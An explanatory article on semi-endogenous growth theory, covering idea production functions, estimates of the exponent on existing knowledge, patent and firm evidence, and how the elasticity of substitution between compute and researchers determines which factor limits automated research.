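# Idea production with semi-endogenous growth: how the scarce factor sets the growth rate of ideas

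## How economists write the production of new ideas

An idea production function is an equation that relates the flow of new ideas in an economy to the people and equipment engaged in research and the stock of ideas from earlier research. Economists developed it to explain why income per person keeps rising over the long run. In the United States, income per person has grown by around 2% a year for the past 150 years, and the economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, traces such sustained growth to the discovery of ideas. Economists now also use the equation to work out what happens to growth when computers and AI systems do part of the research.

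In this literature, an "idea" is a set of instructions for making or doing something, such as the design of a chip, the recipe for an antibiotic or a method of calculation. Everything else that goes into production is an "object", such as a machine, a barrel of oil or an hour of a doctor's time. The economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, built his theory of growth on this distinction.

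### Why the total stock of ideas matters

Objects are rival, meaning that one person's use of an object leaves less of it for others. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use the same idea at the same time. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, retells one of Romer's favourite examples. Until recently, millions of children in developing countries died of diarrhoea, partly because their parents responded to the illness by withholding fluids. Oral rehydration therapy is the discovery that a few cheap minerals and salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, will rehydrate a sick child. Each child needs a separate dose, but the same formula can be used to treat any number of children.

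Because ideas are nonrival, a firm can double its output of computers without inventing the computer again. It can build a second factory identical to the first, with equivalent workers and materials, and use the same design in both. Doubling the objects is therefore enough to double output, and if the design also improves, output more than doubles. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) writes output as Y = F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X is all the objects. Then F(A, 2X) = 2Y, while F(2A, 2X) is greater than 2Y. Economists call the second property increasing returns to scale.

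Economists must count ideas differently from machines when they explain income per person. A computer raises the productivity of one worker, so a million workers need a million computers, but one spreadsheet program can serve all of them. Output per worker therefore depends on the amount of capital per worker and on the total stock of ideas.

In practice, patents and trade secrets can keep people from using an idea, and societies sometimes forget ideas, as happened with Roman concrete. Ideas also cross borders, so Jones warns against applying the theory to a single country without allowing for the ideas it gets from the rest of the world. Luxembourg, for example, uses inventions from other countries as well as its own.

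### Stock, flow and growth rate

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The stock of ideas, A, is everything known at a given date. The flow, written Ȧ and read "A-dot", is the addition to the stock per year. The growth rate, Ȧ/A or g_A, is the flow as a fraction of the stock. If the stock is 10,000 and research adds 400 in a year, the growth rate is 4%. This example counts ideas for simplicity, but A is strictly an index of how much people know, since nobody can count ideas one by one.

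The basic idea production function is

Ȧ = S^λ A^φ

The flow of new ideas equals the number of researchers, S, raised to the power lambda, times the stock of existing ideas, A, raised to the power phi. Many papers include a constant multiplier to set the units. It does not affect the growth results, and setting it to one keeps the equation short.

The exponent λ is the percentage change in the flow of new ideas when research input rises by 1% at one moment. It is below one if researchers working in parallel sometimes make the same discovery. The exponent φ is the percentage change in the flow when the stock of ideas rises by 1% and research inputs stay fixed. Old discoveries help researchers make new ones, as calculus helps an engineer, which raises φ. But researchers may also find the easiest ideas first, which lowers φ. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond with a limited number of fish,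 where each catch makes the next one harder. If this second effect is stronger, φ is negative. Romer's 1990 model sets φ equal to one, while semi-endogenous growth theory, which most work on automated research builds on, sets it below one.

To see the effect of that difference, suppose λ = 1 and φ = ½, values chosen for easy arithmetic rather than estimated from data. Raising a number to the power ½ means taking its square root, so four researchers with a stock of 10,000 ideas produce 4 × √10,000 = 4 × 100 = 400 new ideas in a year, and the stock grows by 4%.

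Next year the stock is 10,400, and its square root is about 102. The same four researchers now produce about 408 ideas, slightly more than before, because they know more. But 408 is only 3.9% of 10,400, so the growth rate has fallen. After about fifty years the stock is near 40,000, the yearly flow has doubled to 800, and the growth rate has halved to 2%. A fixed research staff therefore finds more ideas each year, but the stock grows at an ever lower rate. To keep growth at 4% in the second year, the economy would have needed 416 new ideas, which would have required about 4.08 researchers, 2% more than it had.

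In the example, eight researchers would find twice as many ideas in the first year as four if λ = 1, but only 41% more if λ = ½.

### Balanced growth, level effects and growth effects

A balanced growth path is one on which every quantity grows at a constant rate, possibly zero, and could keep doing so forever. Economists use it to describe the long run, after temporary disturbances have died away.

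To find the path, divide both sides of the idea production function by A:

g_A = S^λ / A^(1−φ)

The left side is constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction on the right grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and the bottom at (1−φ) times the growth rate of ideas. If a constant share of the population works in research, the number of researchers grows at the population growth rate, n. Setting the two rates equal gives

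g_A = λn / (1−φ)

With the numbers above and a population that grows by 2% a year, ideas grow by 0.02/0.5, or 4% a year. The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

The formula contains no term for the share of people who do research. Suppose a government permanently doubles that share, so the example starts with eight researchers instead of four. Their number still grows by 2% a year. Ideas grow by 8% in the first year, but the larger stock makes each further percentage point harder to get, and the growth rate falls back towards 4%. The stock of ideas ends up four times as large as it would otherwise have been, and stays that way. Economists call this a level effect because it raises the path of ideas without changing the long-run growth rate. A growth effect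 changes the long-run rate. For example, if population growth rose from 2% to 3%, ideas would eventually grow by 6% a year instead of 4%.

A one-time rise in researchers' productivity has only a level effect and does not produce permanent growth. Jones gives the example of schooling. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive and all researchers have 20 years of it, they are much more productive than researchers without schooling, but by a constant factor. Research input could grow through quality alone only if schooling kept getting longer or better. An AI tool that doubled every researcher's productivity and then stopped improving would also have only a level effect.

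### Goods and capital

The other half of the economy makes goods. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use the simplest possible equation for it when they turn to automated research:

Y = AL

Output, Y, equals the stock of ideas, A, times the number of workers who make goods, L. Output per worker is therefore A, so a 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes every worker 1% more productive. The equation deliberately omits machines to keep the model simple, so capital is used only in research.

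Capital, K, comes from output that people do not consume. The standard rule is that the economy invests a fixed share of output each year, while a fixed share of the existing capital wears out. With i for the invested share and δ (delta) for the rate of wear,

K̇ = iY − δK

where K̇ is the yearly change in capital. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the invested share at 20% and the rate of wear at 5%, and start with capital worth two and a half years of output. For every 100 units of output there are then 250 units of capital. The economy adds 20 and loses 12.5, so capital grows by 7.5 units, or 3%.

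On a balanced growth path, capital has to grow at the same rate as output. If it grew more slowly, investment, which is a fixed share of output, would keep rising relative to the capital stock, and capital growth would speed up. If it grew faster, its growth would slow down. Since Y = AL, output grows at the sum of the growth rates of ideas and population. In the running example, capital therefore grows by 4% + 2% = 6% a year, while the number of researchers grows by only 2%. As long as ideas grow, capital per researcher keeps rising.

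### Research as a set of tasks

In the basic function, researchers are the only input besides existing knowledge. Real research also uses equipment, and machines now do much of what people once did by hand. Aghion and colleagues list examples from economics, such as typing and distributing papers, getting data from libraries, ordering supplies and solving mathematical problems, and from other fields, such as sequencing genomes and exploring chemical reactions. They therefore treat research as a collection of tasks, some performed by researchers and the rest by capital. Automation moves tasks from researchers to capital. Research input then depends on both S and K, and the flow of ideas depends on S, K and A.

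Data analysis, for example, requires both kinds of task. Computers invert matrices very quickly, as Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A faster computer reduces the time spent on inversion but not the time people spend on these decisions.

Compute, the processing power that AI systems run on, counts as capital in this scheme because the machines that supply it are rival objects, even though the software they run is an idea. Jones lists computers among the rival objects, alongside cars and atoms of carbon, and he separates the design of a chip, which is an idea, from the printed copies of its blueprint, which are objects. Similarly, what an AI model's developers worked out is nonrival, and any number of copies can run at once, but each running copy occupies chips that cannot do another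 job at the same time. Firms buy chips out of invested output, as they do other capital, and the chips wear out or become obsolete.

Growth economists have long disagreed about how to count improvements in quality. A computer that is twice as fast could count as two old computers or as a longer working day for the person who uses it. Jones and Tonetti argue that the task view settles the question. A better computer makes capital more productive at the tasks computers already perform. It does not make people better at the tasks they do unaided, though their wages may rise because those tasks have become more valuable.

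Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish between machines doing all the work of production, which would let them build more machines, and machines doing research, which would let them make better ones. The basic function does not show which input would determine how fast ideas grow if machines took over ever more research tasks, until people did only one in a thousand. It might be capital, which by then would perform nearly every task and grow faster than the population. It could also be researchers, if nobody could finish a project without the few tasks left to them. Trammell and Korinek describe ordinary production today as "bottlenecked by the scarcer factor", and the same may hold for research. The answer depends largely on how readily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution,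 σ (sigma).

### Notation

Economists have no standard notation, and the same Greek letter can mean unrelated things in two papers by the same person. In Jones's 2021 article, a β of 0.5 means that the exponent on existing knowledge is one half, while in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues it means that machines perform half of the research tasks. From here on, each symbol has the meaning in the second column, even if the original paper used it differently.

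| Symbol | Meaning | Other uses to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stock of ideas | Jones and Tonetti write Q for ideas and use A for the productivity of labour; in Trammell and Korinek A multiplies capital |
| φ | Exponent on existing knowledge | Jones (2021) and Jones (2019) write 1−β |
| β | Share of research tasks that capital or AI can perform | 1−φ in the same two articles |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between research inputs or tasks | The exponent on ideas in the goods equation in all of Jones's articles from 2004 to 2021 cited above; Trammell and Korinek write ε for the elasticity |
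| ρ | Replaced by σ, through ρ = (σ−1)/σ | The rate at which people discount the future in Jones (2004) |

With the conversion in the last row, an elasticity of ½ gives ρ = (½ − 1)/½ = −1, and an elasticity of 2 gives ρ = ½. A negative ρ means the elasticity is below one, so research tasks are complements and more of one is a poor replacement for another. A subscripted g is the growth rate of the quantity in the subscript, so g_K is the growth rate of capital. The parameter λ equals one unless stated otherwise.

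## The exponent on existing knowledge

The exponent φ in the idea production function, Ȧ = S^λ A^φ, is an elasticity. With research inputs fixed, a 1% larger stock of ideas raises the yearly flow of new ideas by about 0.5% if φ = 0.5 and lowers it by about 2% if φ = −2.

The condition on research inputs matters because a larger stock of ideas also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on research. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) separates the direct effect of existing knowledge from this effect through spending, using a growth model in which research spending comes out of output. The total effect is the sum of the two, and φ is only the direct effect. Suppose φ is −0.2, a 1% larger stock of ideas raises output and research spending by 1%, and 1% more spending raises the flow of ideas by 0.6%. The total effect is then −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, which is positive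 even though old ideas make new ones harder to find at a given level of research spending.

### How old ideas help and hinder research

Old ideas give researchers tools but leave fewer easy discoveries. Researchers also have to learn what is already known, which takes time. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 finding by the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) that as knowledge grows, inventors are older when they first invent something and research teams are larger. An inventor who starts later has fewer years left to invent, and a project that needs a bigger team leaves fewer people for other projects, so the same number of researchers makes fewer discoveries.

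φ is the net result of all these forces, so an estimate of φ does not reveal which of them is at work. Its size can be illustrated with an economy that has a constant number of researchers and whose stock of ideas initially grows by 2% a year. Each doubling of the stock then takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the doubling before it.

| φ | Yearly flow after the stock has doubled | Years to the first doubling | Further years to the second |
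|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | One quarter of the initial flow | 117 | 933 |
| 0 | Same as the initial flow | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times the initial flow | 41 | 59 |
| 1 | 2 times the initial flow | 35 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times the initial flow | 29 | 21 |

When φ is below 0, existing ideas hinder new discoveries more than they help, so a constant number of researchers finds fewer ideas each year. The stock of ideas still grows, but very slowly. When φ = 0, the two effects cancel out, and a constant number of researchers adds the same number of ideas every year.

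If the exponent is between 0 and 1, the yearly flow of new ideas rises but the growth rate falls, as with the four researchers in the earlier example. If it is exactly 1, the flow rises in proportion to the stock, so a constant research staff produces exponential growth forever.

When φ is above 1, growth speeds up without any extra researchers. At φ = 1.5, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. Economists call this a singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. A φ above 1 is hard to reconcile with the historical record, since growth has stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers has risen greatly.

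### Two meanings of "harder to find"

If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. If φ is below 0, each new idea also makes the next one harder to find in absolute terms. People often confuse these two claims, but only the first applies when φ is 0.5.

Part of the confusion comes from the unit in which people count ideas. Suppose an index of productivity stands at 100. An idea could mean one more point on the index or an improvement of 1%. These are the same at 100, but at 200 a 1% improvement takes two points. With φ = 0.5, the same number of researchers finds points 1.41 times as fast at 200 as at 100. But because each 1% improvement takes twice as many points, it requires 41% more research.

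*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known empirical work on the question, defines "harder to find" in percentage terms. The OECD explains that, under this definition, ideas are not getting harder to find if a constant effective number of researchers can generate exponential improvement. It adds that many researchers do not adopt this framing. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the article, also asks why proportional improvement should be the benchmark.

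Measuring research productivity by percentage improvements makes sense in a theory of growth, because a constant growth rate consists of equal percentage improvements, and the research needed for each one determines whether growth can continue. But whether science is running out of discoveries depends on the sign of φ, and evidence that φ is below 1 does not show whether it is negative.

### The long-run growth rate, line by line

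The derivation starts from the growth rate of ideas, which is the idea production function divided by A:

g_A = S^λ A^(φ−1)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g_A = λ ln S − (1−φ) ln A

The rate at which the logarithm of a quantity changes over time is that quantity's growth rate. Differentiating with respect to time therefore gives

growth rate of g_A = λg_S − (1−φ)g_A

On a balanced growth path g_A is constant, so its own growth rate is zero. This leaves

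g_A = λg_S / (1−φ)

Charles Jones published this result in 1995. If researchers are a constant share of the population, g_S equals n, as in the earlier version of the formula.

The equation for the growth rate of g_A also describes an economy off its balanced path. If ideas grow faster than λg_S/(1−φ), the right side is negative and their growth slows, while below that rate it speeds up. The economy therefore approaches the same long-run rate from either side if φ is below 1 and research input keeps growing. If φ = 1, the term (1−φ)g_A disappears, and growth accelerates as long as the number of researchers rises.

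Suppose the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and λ = 1. If φ = 0.5, the stock of ideas grows by 0.01/0.5, or 2% a year, and doubles about every 35 years. If φ = −2, it grows by 0.01/3, or about 0.33% a year, and doubles about every 208 years.

### What a one-time rise in research does

A one-time rise in research input has only a level effect. To find its size, rearrange the equation for g_A to give the stock of ideas on the balanced path:

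A = (S^λ / g_A)^(1/(1−φ))

If the number of researchers doubles once and then resumes its old growth rate, the stock of ideas ends up higher by a factor of 2^(λ/(1−φ)).

Growth can take a long time to return to its old rate. Jones gives an exact formula for the years in which growth closes half the gap between its initial rate, g_0, and its long-run rate, g*. In the present notation it is

half-life = ln((g_0 + g*)/g_0) / (λg_S)

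When g_0 is close to g*, the fraction inside the logarithm is close to 2. With λ = 1, the half-life is then about ln 2 divided by the growth rate of effective research input. Effective research input is the number of researchers, adjusted for anything that makes each of them more productive. If it grows at 1% a year, the half-life is about 0.69/0.01, or 69 years.

A doubling of researchers is too large a change for the approximation to be accurate. It doubles the growth rate at once, so g_0 is 2g*, and half the gap to g* closes in ln(1.5)/0.01, or about 41 years. Growth recovers from below g* more slowly than it falls from above, so after a halving of researchers, half the gap takes about 110 years to close.

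| Researchers double once, then grow by 1% a year | φ = 0.5 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of ideas before the doubling | 2% | 0.33% |
| Growth just after it | 4% | 0.67% |
| Growth 41 years later | 3% | 0.5% |
| Final stock, relative to no doubling | 4 times | 1.26 times |

The value of φ changes the size of the gain considerably, but both economies converge at the same speed because their research inputs grow at the same rate. Jones's figures can make φ appear to affect that speed. For an economy whose growth falls from 2% to a long-run rate of 1%, he finds a half-life of 203 years if φ = 0.8 and 14 years if φ = −2. By the growth formula, reaching the same long-run rate requires research input to grow by 0.2% a year in the first case and 3% in the second, which accounts for the difference in half-lives.

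Level effects can therefore support growth for decades. Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth in US income per person since 1950 to population growth. The rising share of people who do research accounts for 0.7 points, longer education for 0.5, a better allocation of talent and resources for 0.3, and a larger share of people in jobs for 0.2. All of these sources except population growth have limits, since people cannot spend their whole lives in school and the share who do research cannot exceed 100%.

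Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes, rather than estimates, that 1% more research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent, the ratio implied by φ = −2. On that assumption, research input grew by 3% a year and ideas by 1%. If the share of people in research stopped rising and research input grew by only 1% a year, the growth of ideas would fall gradually towards 0.33%, getting halfway there in about 29 years.

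### Romer's exponent and the growth record

In Romer's 1990 model, where φ and λ both equal 1, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers, so permanently doubling that number permanently doubles the economy's growth rate. A research subsidy would therefore raise the long-run growth rate. As Fort and colleagues recount, Romer recognised that a larger stock of knowledge might make discovery harder, but he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were shrinking.

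Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers in the United States had risen substantially while the growth rate had not. If φ were 1, growth should have risen along with research. With φ below 1, the rising stock of ideas offsets the rising number of researchers, so the growth rate can stay steady even as research expands.

Some economists have criticised Romer's model because it produces steady growth only at one exact value of φ. Semi-endogenous theory might seem open to the same criticism, since it needs population to grow in proportion to itself. Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact, so a theory can take it as given. He adds that living things reproduce in proportion to their number, whereas no comparable process makes the flow of new ideas proportional to the existing stock.

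### Research effort and productivity growth since 1930

Bloom and colleagues tested Romer's assumption on the whole US economy and on particular technologies. They define research productivity as the growth rate of ideas divided by the effective number of researchers, g_A/S. With λ = 1, research productivity equals A^(φ−1). It stays constant if φ = 1, and if φ is below 1 it falls as the stock of ideas, A, rises.

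"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research input by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of skilled workers. The spending also pays for equipment and materials, so the result is not a headcount of researchers. The paper measures the output of ideas by productivity growth in each field, such as the growth in transistors per chip, the growth in crop yields or the decline in deaths from a disease. For the whole economy it uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain.

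If g_A is steady, the growth formula with λ = 1 gives 1−φ = g_S/g_A, so we can estimate φ from just two growth rates. The clearest example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Between 1971 and 2010 the number doubled every two years, or about twenty times. Bloom and colleagues find that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research effort doubled a little over four times. The ratio g_S/g_A is therefore about 4/20, or 0.2, which makes φ about 0.8.

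The research needed to double chip density rose 18-fold over twenty doublings, which multiplied density by about a million. Each doubling therefore raised the research needed for the next one by only about 15%. This corresponds to φ = 0.8, which is close to Romer's value and does not suggest a field near exhaustion.

The economy as a whole looks much less favourable. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers has risen many times over, while total factor productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. Jones infers from these data that φ is about −2 if λ = 1. At that value, each doubling of productivity multiplies the research needed to maintain the same growth rate by eight. For corn and soybeans the implied φ is even lower, around −5 or −6. Bloom and colleagues found φ below 1 nearly everywhere they looked.

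These figures depend on the value assumed for λ. Growth data identify only the ratio λ/(1−φ), which is about one third for the whole economy. If researchers duplicate each other's work so often that λ is only 0.5, then φ is about −0.5. If λ is one third, φ is about 0. So φ is below 1 for any positive λ, but it is below 0 only if λ is greater than about one third.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines what would happen if AI could replace workers. It avoids the problem by using the ratio itself, with a value of 0.32 taken from Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research input eventually raises productivity by about 25%.

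### The rival account: more products, each with its own researchers

Economists who wanted to keep φ = 1 had to explain why growth did not rise with the number of researchers. In 1998 and 1999, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young, and Peter Howitt developed models in which φ equals 1 within each product line or firm, while the number of product lines grows with the economy.

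Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each. If both numbers double, each product still has ten researchers and improves at the same rate as before. If S is the number of researchers and M is the number of products, growth is proportional to S/M. When M rises in proportion to the population, S/M depends only on the share of people who do research.

This account is called fully endogenous because decisions inside the economy determine the long-run growth rate. It fits the same national trends as semi-endogenous theory but has different policy implications. A country that permanently raised the share of its people in research would grow faster forever, whereas with φ below 1 it would get only a level effect. Growth could also continue with a constant population.

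The two theories are hard to tell apart in national data, so Bloom and colleagues studied individual products and firms, where the rival theory still assumes φ = 1. If that assumption were right, a constant number of researchers per product should produce constant growth. But for Moore's law, which concerns a single kind of product, keeping growth constant took 18 times as much research. The results for crops, diseases and firms are also evidence against the assumption. According to Jones, testing it was one of the motives for the study.

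A defender of the theory could answer that "chips" or "corn" still covers many product lines, and that researchers spread out among them. To support this, they would need a measure of product lines chosen independently of the growth data, since otherwise they could always define lines narrowly enough to keep research per line constant. The theory also works only if the number of lines grows exactly as fast as research. If the number of researchers grew by 1% a year and the number of lines by 0.9%, research per line would keep rising, and so would the growth rate.

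Statistical comparisons also favour semi-endogenous models. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Kruse-Andersen (2017) and Herzer (2022) as finding that these models fit recent data on output, productivity and the share of resources in research better than other models do. They add that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get.

### Patents and firms: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

A newer criticism is that productivity growth is an unreliable measure of ideas, because productivity also depends on regulation, market structure, institutions and even the climate. If these became less favourable, growth could stall even if researchers found ideas as easily as before. Fort and colleagues also object that nobody in this literature directly ties the slowdown to a measured rise in the stock of ideas, and that a model with a separate φ for each industry and period can match any data.

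They therefore asked separately how research turns into ideas and how ideas turn into growth. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the familiar puzzle that research spending tripled while the growth of sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among firms listed on the stock market, which may explain why earlier work on such firms reached the opposite conclusion. Measures that weight patents by importance rose in both groups.

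Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents respond to changes in its research spending. In the late 1970s, 1% more spending was associated with 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s with 0.48% more. Growth in a firm's patents remained correlated with growth in its sales per worker, most strongly in the later years. After about 2002, factors common to all firms predicted lower growth, regardless of changes in a firm's own patents.

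These results challenge semi-endogenous growth less than the title suggests. Patents per research dollar correspond to the flow of ideas divided by research input, Ȧ/S, which equals A^φ when λ = 1. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, a rise in this ratio is evidence against φ below 0, but it is compatible with any φ between 0 and 1. For φ to equal 1, patents per dollar would have to rise in proportion to the stock of ideas. The increase from 0.26 to 0.48 is in the response to research spending, which is closer to λ than to φ.

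The findings cast doubt on φ = −2 as a description of discovery itself. Some of the fall in the economy's research productivity may occur after discovery, when firms try to turn ideas into output. Fort and colleagues raise the possibility that firms now gain less from each other's ideas. Using φ = −2 to forecast the effect of more research assumes that such obstacles will keep growing with knowledge, but they may not if they are caused by regulation or market structure. However, patents cover only some ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and be getting harder to find. They also do not claim that their estimates are causal.

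*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without using patents. It relates firms' research directly to their productivity, using Census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, and reports that the return to an extra dollar of research rose sharply. At the same time, new technology more often made rivals' technology obsolete. A firm can therefore earn more from its research while the economy gains less, because some of the new knowledge replaces knowledge already in use. This could explain why growth is slow even though firms' research is productive, but it doesn't show how hard lasting improvements are to find.

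Fort and colleagues describe another explanation, from a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, in which research expands by drawing people from production. Workers differ in their talent for research, so average research productivity falls as more of them move into it. This fall is temporary, so a long-run φ estimated during such an expansion would be too low.

Growiec and colleagues proposed in 2022 that researchers and research capital, such as laboratory equipment, are complements, and that a decline in research capital makes ideas harder to find. If so, the measured φ partly reflects a shortage of equipment, and the benefit of adding equipment depends on how easily it can replace researchers.

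## The elasticity of substitution and what makes a factor scarce

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well equipment, such as compute, can stand in for researchers. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently, in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. If a laboratory minimizes the cost of its research and researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which the laboratory raises its compute per researcher. If σ is zero, the laboratory cannot substitute at all, so its compute per researcher stays the same.

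When wages rise relative to the price of compute, the share of a laboratory's budget spent on researchers rises if σ is below one, stays the same if σ equals one, and falls if σ is above one. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. With σ = 0.5, compute per researcher rises by only about 5%, so the researchers' share of the budget rises. With σ = 2, compute per researcher rises by about 21%, so their share falls.

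### The constant-elasticity function

The standard way to combine two inputs with a given σ is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function:

F = [(BK)^ρ + (CS)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is the amount of research that capital, K, and researchers, S, do together. With λ = 1, the flow of new ideas is Ȧ = A^φ F. B and C are multipliers that turn the raw inputs into effective quantities, BK and CS. They change with automation and better technology, but we take them as given for now.

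The function is easiest to understand at σ = ½, where ρ is −1 and the equation becomes

1/F = 1/(BK) + 1/(CS)

Suppose a laboratory works on one project at a time, and each project has a machine stage followed by a human stage. If each stage takes a hundredth of a year, the laboratory finishes 50 projects a year. With nine times as much effective capital, the machine stage takes a ninth as long, and the laboratory finishes 90. With 99 times the original capital, it finishes 99. More capital can never raise output above 100 projects a year, because the human stage still takes a hundredth of a year.

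### Which input dominates in the long run

To see what happens at other values of σ, take CS outside the brackets:

F = CS × [(BK/CS)^ρ + 1]^(1/ρ)

If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so raising a number to the power ρ gives a result that shrinks to zero as the number grows without bound. As BK/CS grows without bound, the first term in the brackets therefore vanishes, the brackets approach one, and F approaches CS. If CS/BK grows without bound instead, the same steps with BK outside the brackets show that F approaches BK. Aghion and colleagues describe the function as "bounded by its scarcest argument". Research can still grow when CS is the scarce factor. If CS grows by 3% a year, F eventually does too, however fast capital grows.

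If σ is above one, ρ is positive and the result reverses. With BK outside the brackets,

F = BK × [1 + (CS/BK)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As capital outgrows researchers, CS/BK shrinks to zero, and so does any positive power of it. F then approaches BK, the plentiful factor, and research can continue without researchers.

At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula breaks down, because 1/ρ has no value. Economists use the Cobb-Douglas function instead, which is the limit of the CES function when the inputs have explicit weights a and 1−a:

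F = (BK)^a (CS)^(1−a)

The growth rate of F is then a times the growth rate of BK plus (1−a) times that of CS. These weights never change, so both inputs keep contributing to growth.

On a balanced growth path, ideas grow at the growth rate of F divided by (1−φ). Suppose φ = ½, effective capital grows by 10% a year and effective researchers by 1%. If σ is below one, F eventually grows by 1% a year and ideas by 2%. If σ is one and the weights are equal, F grows by 5.5% and ideas by 11%. If σ is above one, F eventually grows by 10% and ideas by 20%. These figures take the growth of capital as given, but more ideas also raise output and investment, which can make growth explosive when σ is one or above.

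### How high the ceiling is

When σ is below one, unlimited capital raises research only to the ceiling CS. That gain depends on σ and on how much researchers matter at the start.

If each input earns what it adds to output at the margin, researchers receive a share s = (CS/F)^ρ of research spending, by the same formula that Jones and Tonetti use for labour's share of income. Unlimited capital raises research from F to CS, so the gain is CS/F. Solving the share formula for this ratio gives

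maximum gain = s^(1/ρ) = s^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table applies the formula to a laboratory that initially spends half its budget on researchers. It also gives the gains from large but finite increases in effective capital, with effective researchers fixed.

| σ | Gain from 100 times as much capital | Gain from a million times as much | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35-fold | 1.35-fold | 1.35-fold |
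| 0.5 | 1.98-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | 6-fold | 24-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 7.5-fold | 88-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | No limit |

As its capital grows, the laboratory reaches its ceiling almost at once if σ = 0.5, but if σ = 0.9 it is still far below the ceiling with a million times its original capital.

A long-run bottleneck can still allow a large and lasting gain. The growth rate of F is the average of the growth rates of BK and CS, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose effective capital grows by 10% a year and effective researchers do not grow at all. Research initially grows by 5% a year, but its growth rate falls toward zero. After 48 years, when effective capital has increased 100-fold, research grows by 0.1% a year if σ = 0.5 and by 3.7% if σ = 0.9. With σ = 0.9, it still grows by 1.8% a year after 145 years.

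The formula also applies with the roles reversed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, holds compute fixed and assumes an unlimited supply of AI researchers. With equal shares and σ = 0.83, AI software could improve at most 32 times as fast as today.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the whole economy. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that now account for a third of GDP, so s, the share of everything else, is two thirds. Output rises by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level if σ is 0.75. If machines become infinitely productive at software alone, which is 2% of GDP, output rises by only about 2% when σ is 0.5.

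### What "scarce" means

With σ below one, the scarce factor is the one whose effective quantity grows more slowly. The effective quantity of researchers grows at g_C + g_S, and that of capital at g_B + g_K. If g_C + g_S stays below g_B + g_K, the ratio BK/CS grows without bound and researchers are scarce; if it stays above, capital is scarce. The comparison does not depend on the number of researchers, their wages or their importance to the laboratory today.

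Two hypothetical laboratories, both with σ = ½ and constant B and C, illustrate the difference. One has few researchers, but their number grows fast, while the other has a large, fixed number of researchers.

| | Small laboratory | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Effective researchers | 20, growing by 20% a year | 5,000, fixed |
| Effective capital | 200, growing by 5% a year | 500, growing by 5% a year |
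| Researchers' share of spending at the start | 91% | 9% |
| Years until the shares are equal | 17 | 47 |
| Researchers' share after 100 years | Almost 0% | 93% |
| Scarce factor | Capital | Researchers |

Capital is the scarce factor at the small laboratory because it grows more slowly than the number of researchers, and it will eventually limit the growth of the laboratory's research to 5% a year. A manager there would still be right to say that the laboratory is short of people today, because doubling its researchers would raise its research by 83%, while doubling its capital would raise it by only 5%.

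The large laboratory is short of equipment today, since doubling its capital would raise research by 83%. But its researchers are the scarce factor, because research will level off at 11 times its initial level as capital accumulates.

The small laboratory's growth rates could not last, however, because after a century it would employ more than a billion researchers. Once its staff grew by less than 5% a year, researchers would become the scarce factor there too. To identify the scarce factor, we therefore need growth rates that can persist, and the rates seen during a rapid expansion may not. If both effective quantities grew at exactly 5%, neither would become scarce, and the spending shares would not change.

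### Spending shares and Baumol's cost disease

In both laboratories, nearly the whole budget ends up being spent on the scarce factor. The CES function implies this whenever σ is below one, which makes ρ negative. Spending on capital divided by spending on researchers equals (BK/CS)^ρ, so as capital outgrows researchers, this ratio falls toward zero and the researchers' share of spending approaches one.

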